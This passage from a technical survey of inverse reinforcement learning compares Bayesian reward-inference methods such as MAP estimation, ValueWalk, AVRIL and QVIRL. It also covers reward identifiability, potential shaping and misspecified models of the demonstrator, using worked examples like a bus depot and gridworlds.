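Users who want a single reward can take the posterior mean or the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, which is the reward with the highest posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir noted that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy is a MAP estimate with a Laplace prior, which corresponds to the algorithm's penalty on large rewards. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends this to a family of methods by replacing the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f)$, where $f$ is any score of how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

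| Method | Score $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's return minus the best possible return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without the wider margin for dissimilar policies | A power of the same difference | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
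| Policy matching | Minus the squared error in action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy trajectory model | Log-likelihood of the trajectories | Uniform |

The table helps compare methods because it separates what each one counts as a good fit from what it prefers among good fits. But most of these scores are not log-probabilities of behaviour, so the spread of such a "posterior" doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty. Writing the methods in this form also doesn't remove their original weaknesses. For example, in the first row, a reward of zero everywhere scores 0, and only sampling noise can produce a higher score.

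Choi and Kim also argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean, because the mean averages over many rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action tends to move right and the other returns to the first state. Moving right is always optimal, and the demonstrator does so once in each state. The observer knows the three zeros and infers the two end rewards, which must lie between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the returning action, which contradicts the demonstrator, while the MAP policy is correct.

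The example is weaker evidence against the posterior mean than it looks. Choi and Kim say they centred the prior on the true rewards, but they used wide Gaussians truncated at 0 and 1. Truncation left the prior's peak at the true rewards but moved its means far from them, to about 0.47 and 0.54, which favours the MAP estimate. With a uniform prior, which removes this advantage, the MAP estimate still gave the right policy and the mean did worse than before. Yet the mean-reward policy has the highest average return over the posterior by construction. It disagrees with the demonstrator because, given this prior and $\beta$, five choices are weak evidence. Someone who wants a policy that agrees with the demonstrations therefore has reason to prefer the MAP estimate, but someone who wants return and trusts the prior and $\beta$ does not.

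Their gridworld experiments are mixed too. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost less return than the mean-reward policy in all four comparisons, though the difference was large in only one (0.16 against 2.21). With a uniform prior it lost less in three of the four, but the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in every case. When the prior and the choice model are both right, the policy for the exact posterior mean can't do worse on average than the MAP policy. The MAP policy's better results with the correct prior therefore suggest chance, a sampler that had not converged, or a demonstrator who didn't choose as the model assumed.

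### Sampling action values

PolicyWalk has to update the optimal policy as the reward changes, which becomes slow in larger environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) avoids this planning with ValueWalk, a method that proposes action values first and then computes the reward from them by the Bellman subtraction. It evaluates the prior on the reward and the likelihood on the action values, then accepts or rejects the proposal. A correction factor accounts for how the subtraction stretches volumes, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. The calculation is also differentiable, so the walk can follow gradients and take long steps to rewards that are still probable.

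The table gives the seconds each method needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, as they should. The posterior also shows more than a single best guess could. The demonstrator heads for a corner that ends the episode and gives a reward of 10. Under the posterior, the corner's reward could be positive or mildly negative, because the demonstrator might be seeking the corner or escaping from everywhere else. The corner's reward can be negative only if the other rewards are negative too, which separate ranges for each state would not show.

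Sampling is still slow. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while the next method took one to five minutes.

### AVRIL and its missing uncertainty

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method for settings like intensive care, where nobody can test a policy on patients. Their method, AVRIL, replaces sampling with variational inference. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state or state-action pair, which together define a distribution $q$. A second network outputs a single set of action values $Q$. Training maximises, over the recorded transitions,

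$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \Big[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The first term fits the choices, and the second keeps the reward distribution near the prior. The third links the two networks by making the reward that $Q$ implies probable under $q$. On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than five other methods.

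The method's weak point is that it trains a single $Q$ for the whole reward distribution, which Chan and van der Schaar themselves call "theoretically suspect". Different rewards have different action values, so a posterior over rewards needs a matching distribution over $Q$s. The third term pulls the reward distribution towards the one reward that the single $Q$ implies, which makes the distribution too narrow.

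This can badly distort the spread. Suppose the prior for one state-action pair is a standard normal distribution and $Q$ implies a reward of 0 there. The last two terms are then largest when $q$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. The variance doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the reported uncertainty reflects a setting the modeller chose. Bajgar and colleagues found similar sensitivity on a three-by-three grid, where raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the spread and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

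### QVIRL

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps the speed of variational inference but puts the distribution over action values. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each optimal action value, and an embedding that determines how strongly any two values correlate. The Bellman subtraction then turns this distribution into one over rewards.

The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Demonstrations therefore leave the overall level of the values very uncertain, but neighbouring states share that uncertainty. Suppose an action value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.99. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance of the reward is

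$$100 - 2(0.9)(99) + 0.81(100) = 2.8,$$

a standard deviation of 1.7. If the method ignored the correlation, it would report 13.5.

The subtraction requires the maximum of several correlated Gaussian variables, which is not Gaussian. QVIRL combines the actions one at a time and replaces each intermediate maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. A second approximation gives the probability of each observed choice, averaged over the uncertain action values.

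The training objective sums the logarithms of these averaged probabilities and subtracts the divergence of the reward distribution from the prior. The standard variational objective averages the logarithms instead. In the example with two candidate rewards, the standard objective gives exactly 88 per cent for reward A, while QVIRL's gives 64 per cent. QVIRL's result is underconfident in this case, which is at least safer for a cautious agent than overconfidence.

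### One hundred gridworlds

The main test used 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. Bajgar and colleagues treated 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the exact posterior and measured how often a state's true reward fell inside each method's 90 per cent interval. The rate was 0.89 for ValueWalk, 0.90 for QVIRL and 0.52 for AVRIL, even though the researchers gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and chose its $\lambda$ by comparison with the exact posterior on separate grids.

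Good coverage alone proves little here because the simulation drew the true rewards from the same prior that the methods used, so intervals copied from the prior would also have covered about 90 per cent. Better evidence for QVIRL is that its distributions were much closer to the exact ones than AVRIL's were, with an average distance of 0.49 against 1.70. The policies' returns are also informative. They are scaled in the table so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. "Cautious" policies maximise the average return over the worst tenth of each method's posterior.

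| Policy | True reward | Average over exact posterior | Worst tenth of exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

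QVIRL's mean-reward policy performed almost as well as the exact method's, while AVRIL's did worse than random actions. The cautious variant is less convincing. With QVIRL, it lowered average return by 17 points and improved the worst tenth by 0.7, well within the noise. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. Even with the exact posterior, the cautious variant gained only about two points.

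The last row shows how a cautious agent evaluates the policy that is best under the true reward. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and this policy doesn't avoid the others, so an agent that has only the posterior has to treat it as risky.

In larger environments no exact posterior is available for comparison, so the evidence is indirect. QVIRL learned to play Atari games from raw pixels, a first for a Bayesian method, and scored close to IQ-Learn. AVRIL did much worse on Pong, averaging −5.2 points. QVIRL also predicted held-out choices better than IQ-Learn, perhaps partly because it averages over uncertain values, which makes its mistakes less confident. These results support QVIRL as an imitation method, but they don't test whether its intervals are the right width.

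### Choosing the next demonstration

An observer can also use the posterior to work out which demonstration would be most useful. The *expected information gain* of an observation is the average amount by which it would reduce the posterior's entropy. In the example with two rewards, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and seeing a single choice leaves 0.53 bits on average, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. The observer would learn nothing from a state where both rewards predict the same choices, however many times the demonstrator acted there.

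Bajgar and colleagues used this rule to choose starting states for up to 30 further demonstrations in the gridworlds. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries, probably because its spread didn't respond properly to new data, which led the rule to choose the wrong states. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, QVIRL did much better with chosen starting states than with random ones.

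Learning the reward everywhere can be wasteful, since some differences between rewards never affect what the robot should do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore proposes choosing demonstrations for what they reveal about *regret*, the return that the current policy loses by not being optimal.

### Certainty within the model

The gridworld test favoured QVIRL because the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model, the methods were given the true $\beta$, and the rewards came from the assumed prior. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong $\beta$. With little data, QVIRL did best when the assumed $\beta$ was below the true one, and in general a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

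A posterior compares candidate rewards under one model of the demonstrator. Some of its spread will remain however much data arrives, because some rewards predict identical behaviour. The rest can disappear even when the model is wrong. Brown and colleagues likewise note that BROIL protects only against the uncertainty that the agent represents and doesn't guarantee safety.

Suppose the observer with two candidate rewards sees 100 choices, 67 of action 1 and 33 of action 2. The odds in favor of reward A are now $e^{68}$, or more than $10^{29}$ to one. But under reward A, the observer should expect about 88 choices of action 1, far more than the 67 observed. A smaller gap in value or a lower $\beta$ would fit the data well, but the observer's model allows neither. Almost all of the posterior probability is on reward A, so a cautious policy computed from this posterior would be the same as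 a reckless one.

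## Finding what the demonstrations leave undetermined

The part of a posterior's spread that more data cannot remove depends on which rewards are *identifiable*. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Demonstrations in one environment almost never identify the reward. But if the demonstrator follows the causal model, we can write down every reward that unlimited demonstrations would not rule out, and work out which predictions those rewards share.

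### Every reward that fits

Under the causal model, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Replacing $Q$ with the right-hand side of its soft Bellman equation and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Demonstrations reveal $\pi$, and we are taking the transition probabilities as known, but we don't know $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that it could be anything. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, put it in place of $V(s)$, and let $r$ be the result. The action value under this reward is

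$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s),$$

and its log-sum-exp over actions is $v(s)$, because the probabilities add to one. So the numbers we picked satisfy the soft Bellman equations. Those equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $v$ is the soft value function for this reward, and the policy is the one we observed.

If two choices $v$ and $v'$ give the rewards $r$ and $r'$, then with $\Phi = v - v'$,

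$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is the same *potential shaping* that AIRL separates from its reward. It adds $\Phi(s')$ to the demonstrator's reward on entering state $s'$ and subtracts it on leaving.

The demonstrations therefore leave one free number per state. The bus depot has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to find. The manager's choices supply only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free.

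Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives $r = \log \pi$, so the reward for each action is the log of the probability that the demonstrator chooses it. A demonstrator with this reward prefers some actions to others and doesn't care where they lead. Yet the reward perfectly fits even a demonstrator who cares only about the destination.

### What the free numbers change

Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, whose only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Rewards are undiscounted, so they total 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and the soft policy picks $a$ with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or 73 per cent. Now suppose the two actions swap destinations, so that $b$ leads to the second state and $a$ ends the episode.

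| | True reward | $\log \pi$ reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0 | −0.31 |
| Action $b$ | 1 | −1.31 |
| Only action in the second state | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of $b$ before the swap | 27% | 27% |
| Probability of $b$ after the swap | 95% | 27% |

Under the true reward, $b$ is now worth 3 and $a$ is worth 0. The second state is worth 0 under the $\log \pi$ reward, so the swap makes no difference under that reward.

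Other rewards that fit the original behaviour give different predictions. Let $x$ be the reward in the second state. A reward fits the original behaviour whenever $r(a) + x - r(b) = 1$. After the swap, the log-odds of $b$ are $r(b) + x - r(a) = 2x - 1$. The original behaviour does not constrain $x$, so for any probability of $b$ strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, some reward fits that behaviour perfectly and predicts that probability after the swap.

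Fu and colleagues trace this kind of failure to shaped rewards that depend only on the state and action. A shaping term that depends on the actual next state remains harmless when the transitions change. In the example, a reward with this term would need a value for taking $b$ and arriving in the second state, but the demonstrations don't include that transition. The $\log \pi$ reward has a single value for $b$, which reflects where $b$ led before the transitions changed.

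### Other kinds of data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited data of different kinds. When the rationality coefficient is known, the single-choice model based on $Q^*$ leaves exactly as much ambiguity as the causal model. A demonstrator who always takes the best action leaves much more. In the example, seeing $a$ every time would show only that $a$ has the higher total, whereas seeing it 73 per cent of the time shows that the difference between the totals is exactly 1.

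| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities of a noisy demonstrator in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states |
| Trajectories of a noisy demonstrator | The same, plus any change to transitions that no trajectory can reach |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
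| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |

The last row allows almost any reward in unvisited states, as long as it doesn't tempt the demonstrator to go there.

When the reward can depend on how an action turns out, moving reward between next states can leave the action's average reward unchanged. The motorway's average of −18 comes from −14 on clear mornings and −34 on jammed ones, but the driver's choice of road depends only on the average. Rewards of −22.5 when clear and 0 when jammed therefore fit just as well. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 20 to 60 per cent, the average falls to −26 under the true rewards but rises to −9 under the alternative ones. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits perfectly in the old environment can have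 any average in the new one. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, so a modeller can avoid this particular problem by ruling out such rewards.

Asking people to compare pieces of trajectories can fill the gap. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if people's choices have Boltzmann noise. In the example, a demonstrator asked to choose between the second state's action and nothing would pick the action 88 per cent of the time, which implies $x = 2$. This inference also relies on the noise having the assumed form, because noiseless comparisons would show only that $x$ is positive.

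### The same preferences in another environment

The swap makes behaviour harder to predict, but observing the demonstrator after it would help us infer the rewards. If the demonstrator then picks $b$ 95 per cent of the time, $2x - 1 = 3$, so $x = 2$, and the original behaviour gives $r(b) - r(a) = 1$. Only the overall level of the first state's rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice here because every episode passes through that state exactly once.

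Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. Each reward has to satisfy two equations,

$$\log \pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1 T^1_a v_1 = \log \pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2 T^2_a v_2,$$

one equality for every state and action, where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The unknowns are the soft values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. We stack the blocks $(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)$ for all actions into one matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S|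 - 1$. There are $2|S|$ unknowns, and one always stays free because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. The test extends to three or more demonstrators.

Suppose a second bus depot has the same costs but uses the better engine, which wears out in one month in ten rather than one in two. The matrix then has the required rank of 3, so the two records together determine the costs up to a constant. One of the four equations is left over and provides a partial check that the managers share the same costs.

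Cao and colleagues warn that equations that pass the rank test also need to be well conditioned in practice, meaning that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the solution. If the second engine wore out in 45 months out of 100 instead of 10, the rank would still be 3, but the two depots would be so alike that the same errors in the logarithms of the choice probabilities would distort the inferred values at least eight times as much. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank itself is sensitive to small errors in the estimated transitions, and give a separate condition for that case.

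If the demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, the rewards are identifiable when the available actions have sufficiently varied effects. The depot meets this condition too. But Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards can't be identified from any number of demonstrators when the environment includes a variable that nobody can influence, such as the weather. Drivers' choices can't reveal how much they enjoy sunny mornings, because every road is equally sunny. This gap is harmless as long as the drivers can't control the weather.

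An observer who can design environments can narrow down the reward further. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider demonstrators who always act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. If the observer can impose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to find the reward up to scale and an additive constant. A psychologist can run some such experiments by rebuilding a mouse's maze, but they are impossible for someone who has only a fixed set of driving records.

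### Known deadlines

A deadline can also resolve the ambiguity. If the reward function is the same at every step and the demonstrator plans for a fixed number of steps, shaping leaves a term for the final state that does not cancel, which changes behaviour as the deadline approaches.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for environments where each action has only one possible outcome. With a single starting state, the causal model always determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant. Whether we can split those totals into rewards for single actions depends on which moves the environment allows. We can't do this for a knight on a chessboard, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. With no discounting, we can add 1 to every reward on white squares and subtract 1 from every reward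 on black ones. The totals for all trajectories of the same length from the same start then change by the same amount, so the knight's behaviour doesn't change.

Letting the knight stay on its starting square removes the pattern. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards are then identifiable up to a constant, provided the knight can reach every square within $d$ moves and the horizon is at least $d + 1$ steps. Two loops through the starting state also work if their lengths have no common factor greater than 1, though the horizon must be longer. Their result extends to random transitions if each state has as many actions with independent effects as possible next states.

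These results require the demonstrator's action probabilities for each number of steps remaining, as well as any reward for the final state, so they suit a game with a fixed number of turns much better than a commute. Randomness in the environment can also make rewards impossible to infer. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is random whatever the demonstrator does. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, but the demonstrator acts at random because no action makes that state more likely.

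### Assumptions in place of data

AIRL assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that if this is true and the environment satisfies a condition called *decomposability*, any state-only reward that reproduces the optimal policy also gives the right policy under all other transition dynamics. Decomposability requires a chain of links between any two states, where two states are linked if some other state can lead to either of them.

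Cao and colleagues point out that decomposability leaves the role of actions unclear. If there is only one action, random transitions can link all the states, but the demonstrator never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about the reward. Their exact condition is that any assignment of values to states must be constant if, in every state, all actions lead to the same average next value. This is equivalent to decomposability when each action has only one possible outcome. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes environments that satisfy decomposability but where AIRL can't recover the reward.

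Sometimes the data can refute the assumption that the reward is state-only. Under that assumption, the manager can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. The replacement rate for sound engines would then imply that a worn engine is worth 4.9 more than a sound one, but the rate for worn engines would imply that the two are worth the same. No state-only reward fits both rates, as we should expect when replacing an engine costs money. In the example with $a$ and $b$, however, a state-only reward with $x = 1$ fits the data perfectly, but it predicts $b$ 73 per cent of the time after the swap, when the correct figure is 95 per cent.

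We don't need that assumption if we know the reward of an anchor action or the average reward of a reference policy. At the depot, we only need to know that replacing an engine costs the same in both states. If we set that cost to 0 when it is really 3, every inferred reward rises by 3, which doesn't change any choices. But researchers sometimes set an anchor's reward to zero purely by convention. Doing this for the second state in the example makes $x = 0$, which gives the same 27 per cent as the $\log \pi$ reward.

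Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also reduces the ambiguity, and Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers rewards that can change at every step, for which the demonstrations leave one number undetermined per state per step. One of its methods assumes that the reward rarely changes. It works backwards from the end, extending each period of constant reward until no constant reward fits, and provably finds the smallest number of changes. The other looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features beforehand. Both methods choose the simplest explanation, which may not be the true one, and several rewards may be equally simple.

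### Reporting the whole set

We can report every reward that fits the demonstrations, called the *feasible set*, instead of choosing one. For an optimal demonstrator, Amin and Singh describe this set with linear inequalities, and each additional environment adds more inequalities. For the causal model, the set contains every reward of the form $\log \pi$ plus a shaping term.

Such a set becomes useful when we add limits we can defend. In the example, suppose we know only that the second state's reward is between 1 and 3. The probability of $b$ after the swap must then be between 73 and 99 per cent. This range is wide, but it excludes the $\log \pi$ prediction, and a user can see how much of the range comes from the assumed limits.

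Someone who needs a single reward could use the set's *centroid*, which is the average of its members. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives a formula for it when the demonstrator follows a deterministic optimal policy. The centroid depends on the prior we use to weight the members. With equal weights, limits of 1 and 3 give $x = 2$, which happens to be correct, while limits of 0 and 2 give $x = 1$ and a prediction of 73 per cent. The centroid is a reasonable compromise if the limits are sensible, but reporting it alone hides how much the rewards in the set differ.

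### Predictions that all the rewards share

Many uses don't require us to choose between the rewards. A robot can use any of them to compute the best policy in the original environment, and we can safely use any of them to compare policies there, as the work on confidence intervals showed.

van der Laan and colleagues add predictions about what happens when some actions are no longer available. Suppose the depot bans the replacement of sound engines. Every reward that fits implies that the manager will then replace 48 per cent of worn engines, down from 50. We can calculate this from $\log \pi$ without knowing what an engine costs.

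Predictions are also safe under known changes to the reward, like the rise in engine prices. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Denmark, which taxes new cars heavily and has varied the rate too little for past records to show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead inferred preferences from how people owned and traded cars, then simulated lower rates. A tax is a known charge on one action, so we can predict its direct effect once we know how much a krone counts in the reward. But a lower tax would probably change used-car prices too. That would alter what follows from a purchase, and predictions about such changes can depend on which reward we chose.

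### Checking a recovered reward

A basic check of a learned reward is to discard any policy trained alongside it, train a new one from scratch on that reward in the original environment, and compare the new policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. This catches rewards that worked only as a training signal, such as GAIL's. It doesn't catch a wrong choice of reward within the feasible set, since the reward $\log \pi$ passes perfectly.

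The next check is to change the transitions. Ideally we have held-out demonstrations from a second environment and can test whether the reward predicts them. In simulation we can use the true reward instead, as in the test with the disabled ant. If we have neither, we can take several rewards that fit the original demonstrations, change the transitions in a simulator and compare their predictions. For the swap, $\log \pi$ gives 27 per cent, the state-only reward 73 and a correctly anchored reward 95. When the candidates disagree this much, the original demonstrations don't determine which prediction is right, and we need another environment or an assumption we can defend.

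We can also compare two rewards directly, but subtracting one from the other would count harmless shaping and scaling as differences. Distances such as EPIC and STARC are designed to ignore both. A simple version first computes each state's value under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. We then add the discounted average value of the next state to each reward and subtract the value of the current state, which cancels any shaping. Finally, we scale both sets of results to the same length and measure the distance between them.

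With the original transitions, the true reward and the $\log \pi$ reward both become 0.5 for $a$, −0.5 for $b$ and 0 in the second state, so the distance is zero. With the swapped transitions, the true reward becomes −1.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$, while the $\log \pi$ reward still becomes 0.5 and −0.5. After scaling, these are exact opposites, so the distance is the largest possible. A small distance under the training transitions is therefore weak evidence that a reward will transfer, and we should calculate the distance with the transitions of the environment where we plan to use the reward.

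## Testing the assumed model of the demonstrator

The checks in the previous section take the choice model as given. If the demonstrator chooses in some other way, a reward can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong about what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose the bus depot manager has the same costs as before but thinks only about the current month. This manager replaces 5 per cent of sound engines and 19 per cent of worn ones. An observer knows a replacement costs 3 and assumes the manager plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

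| State and action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, keep | −0.08 | 0.51 |
| Worn, keep | −1.55 | −0.37 |

The inferred rewards reproduce both replacement rates exactly. The observer concludes that worn engines are cheap to run, but the manager is actually ignoring the future. If the depot then buys the better engine, which has a one in ten chance of wearing out each month, the observer expects the manager to replace 37 per cent of worn engines, but the manager still replaces 19 per cent.

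### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could conclude without assuming any choice model. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. For a driver who always takes the motorway, each of these splits works:

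- The driver maximises reward, and minutes and tolls carry penalties.
- The driver minimises reward, and minutes and tolls carry bonuses of the same size.
- The driver takes the motorway whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero.

The first two agree on every possible road network, so we can't distinguish them by watching the driver in more cities. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

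When several explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest, but that does not rule out the second or third split. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. The third split is almost that simple, since it consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The second differs from the first only by two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

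Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The formal results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable split has the shortest description. But adding the two minus signs takes little code in any ordinary language, and it makes the inferred reward the exact opposite of the true one.

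### Assumptions and evidence from outside the policy

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what planning is roughly sensible. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and it excludes the reward-minimising driver by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

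Another reply is to look at how the demonstrator decides as well as what they do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confident play has convinced her that he has the tens. The call fits both motives, but we could tell which she has if we knew her reasoning. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. If she were human, we could watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her play would also require normative assumptions.

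A third option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the rewards of some tasks are known or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. When assuming near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

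They tested this in mazes with 12 simulated demonstrators. Some could see only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptations along the way, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also had Boltzmann noise. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner collects when it plans with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Model of the demonstrator | Average score |
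|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |

Ignoring bias lowered the score less here than ignoring noise. The score under the assumption of an optimal demonstrator was 82.8 per cent when the actual demonstrator was short-sighted, but only 8.5 per cent when it was unbiased and noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and the test requires little more than finding that square. Errors matter more in the depot because the observer there has to get the relative sizes of the costs right.

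Learning the planner also lowered performance. For an unbiased demonstrator without noise, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent and the network trained with known rewards scored 86.9. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They also gave each method 8,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone is likely to collect from a person.

Their most useful result for checking models, reported in the appendix, is how often each method predicted the same demonstrator's actions after the maze walls had moved.

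| Method | Actions predicted | Score of inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner, starting from an optimal one | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward. This is an example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. With no assumption that the demonstrator plans well, the network learned a planner and a reward that were each wrong but together predicted behaviour well. Accuracy is a crude measure in these mazes because several actions are often equally good, but choosing a method by its accuracy on new mazes would still have selected the one with the worst reward.

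An observer who knows about a person's bias can sometimes learn more about their preferences from biased choices than from rational ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

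### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They assume unlimited data, so any error in the inferred reward comes from the assumed model.

| Assumed model | Departure | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
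| Single-choice Boltzmann | A different $\beta$ | The ranking of all policies |
| Single-choice Boltzmann | Any noise that leaves the best actions most frequent and every action possible | The best policies |
| Causal entropy | A different weight on entropy | The ranking of all policies |
| Perfect optimality | Any | Nothing guaranteed |
| Any of these | A wrong discount factor or wrong transitions | Nothing guaranteed |

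The second row covers a driver who is careful by day and careless at night. The observer still learns which route is best, though possibly not by how much. That row doesn't cover every demonstrator who follows the causal model. Suppose that, on the small map with three routes from A to B, we raise the direct road's reward from −2 to −1.9, making it the best route. A causal-model demonstrator still heads for junction C 64 per cent of the time because two roads lead on from there. An observer who assumes the single-choice model would conclude that going via C is better.

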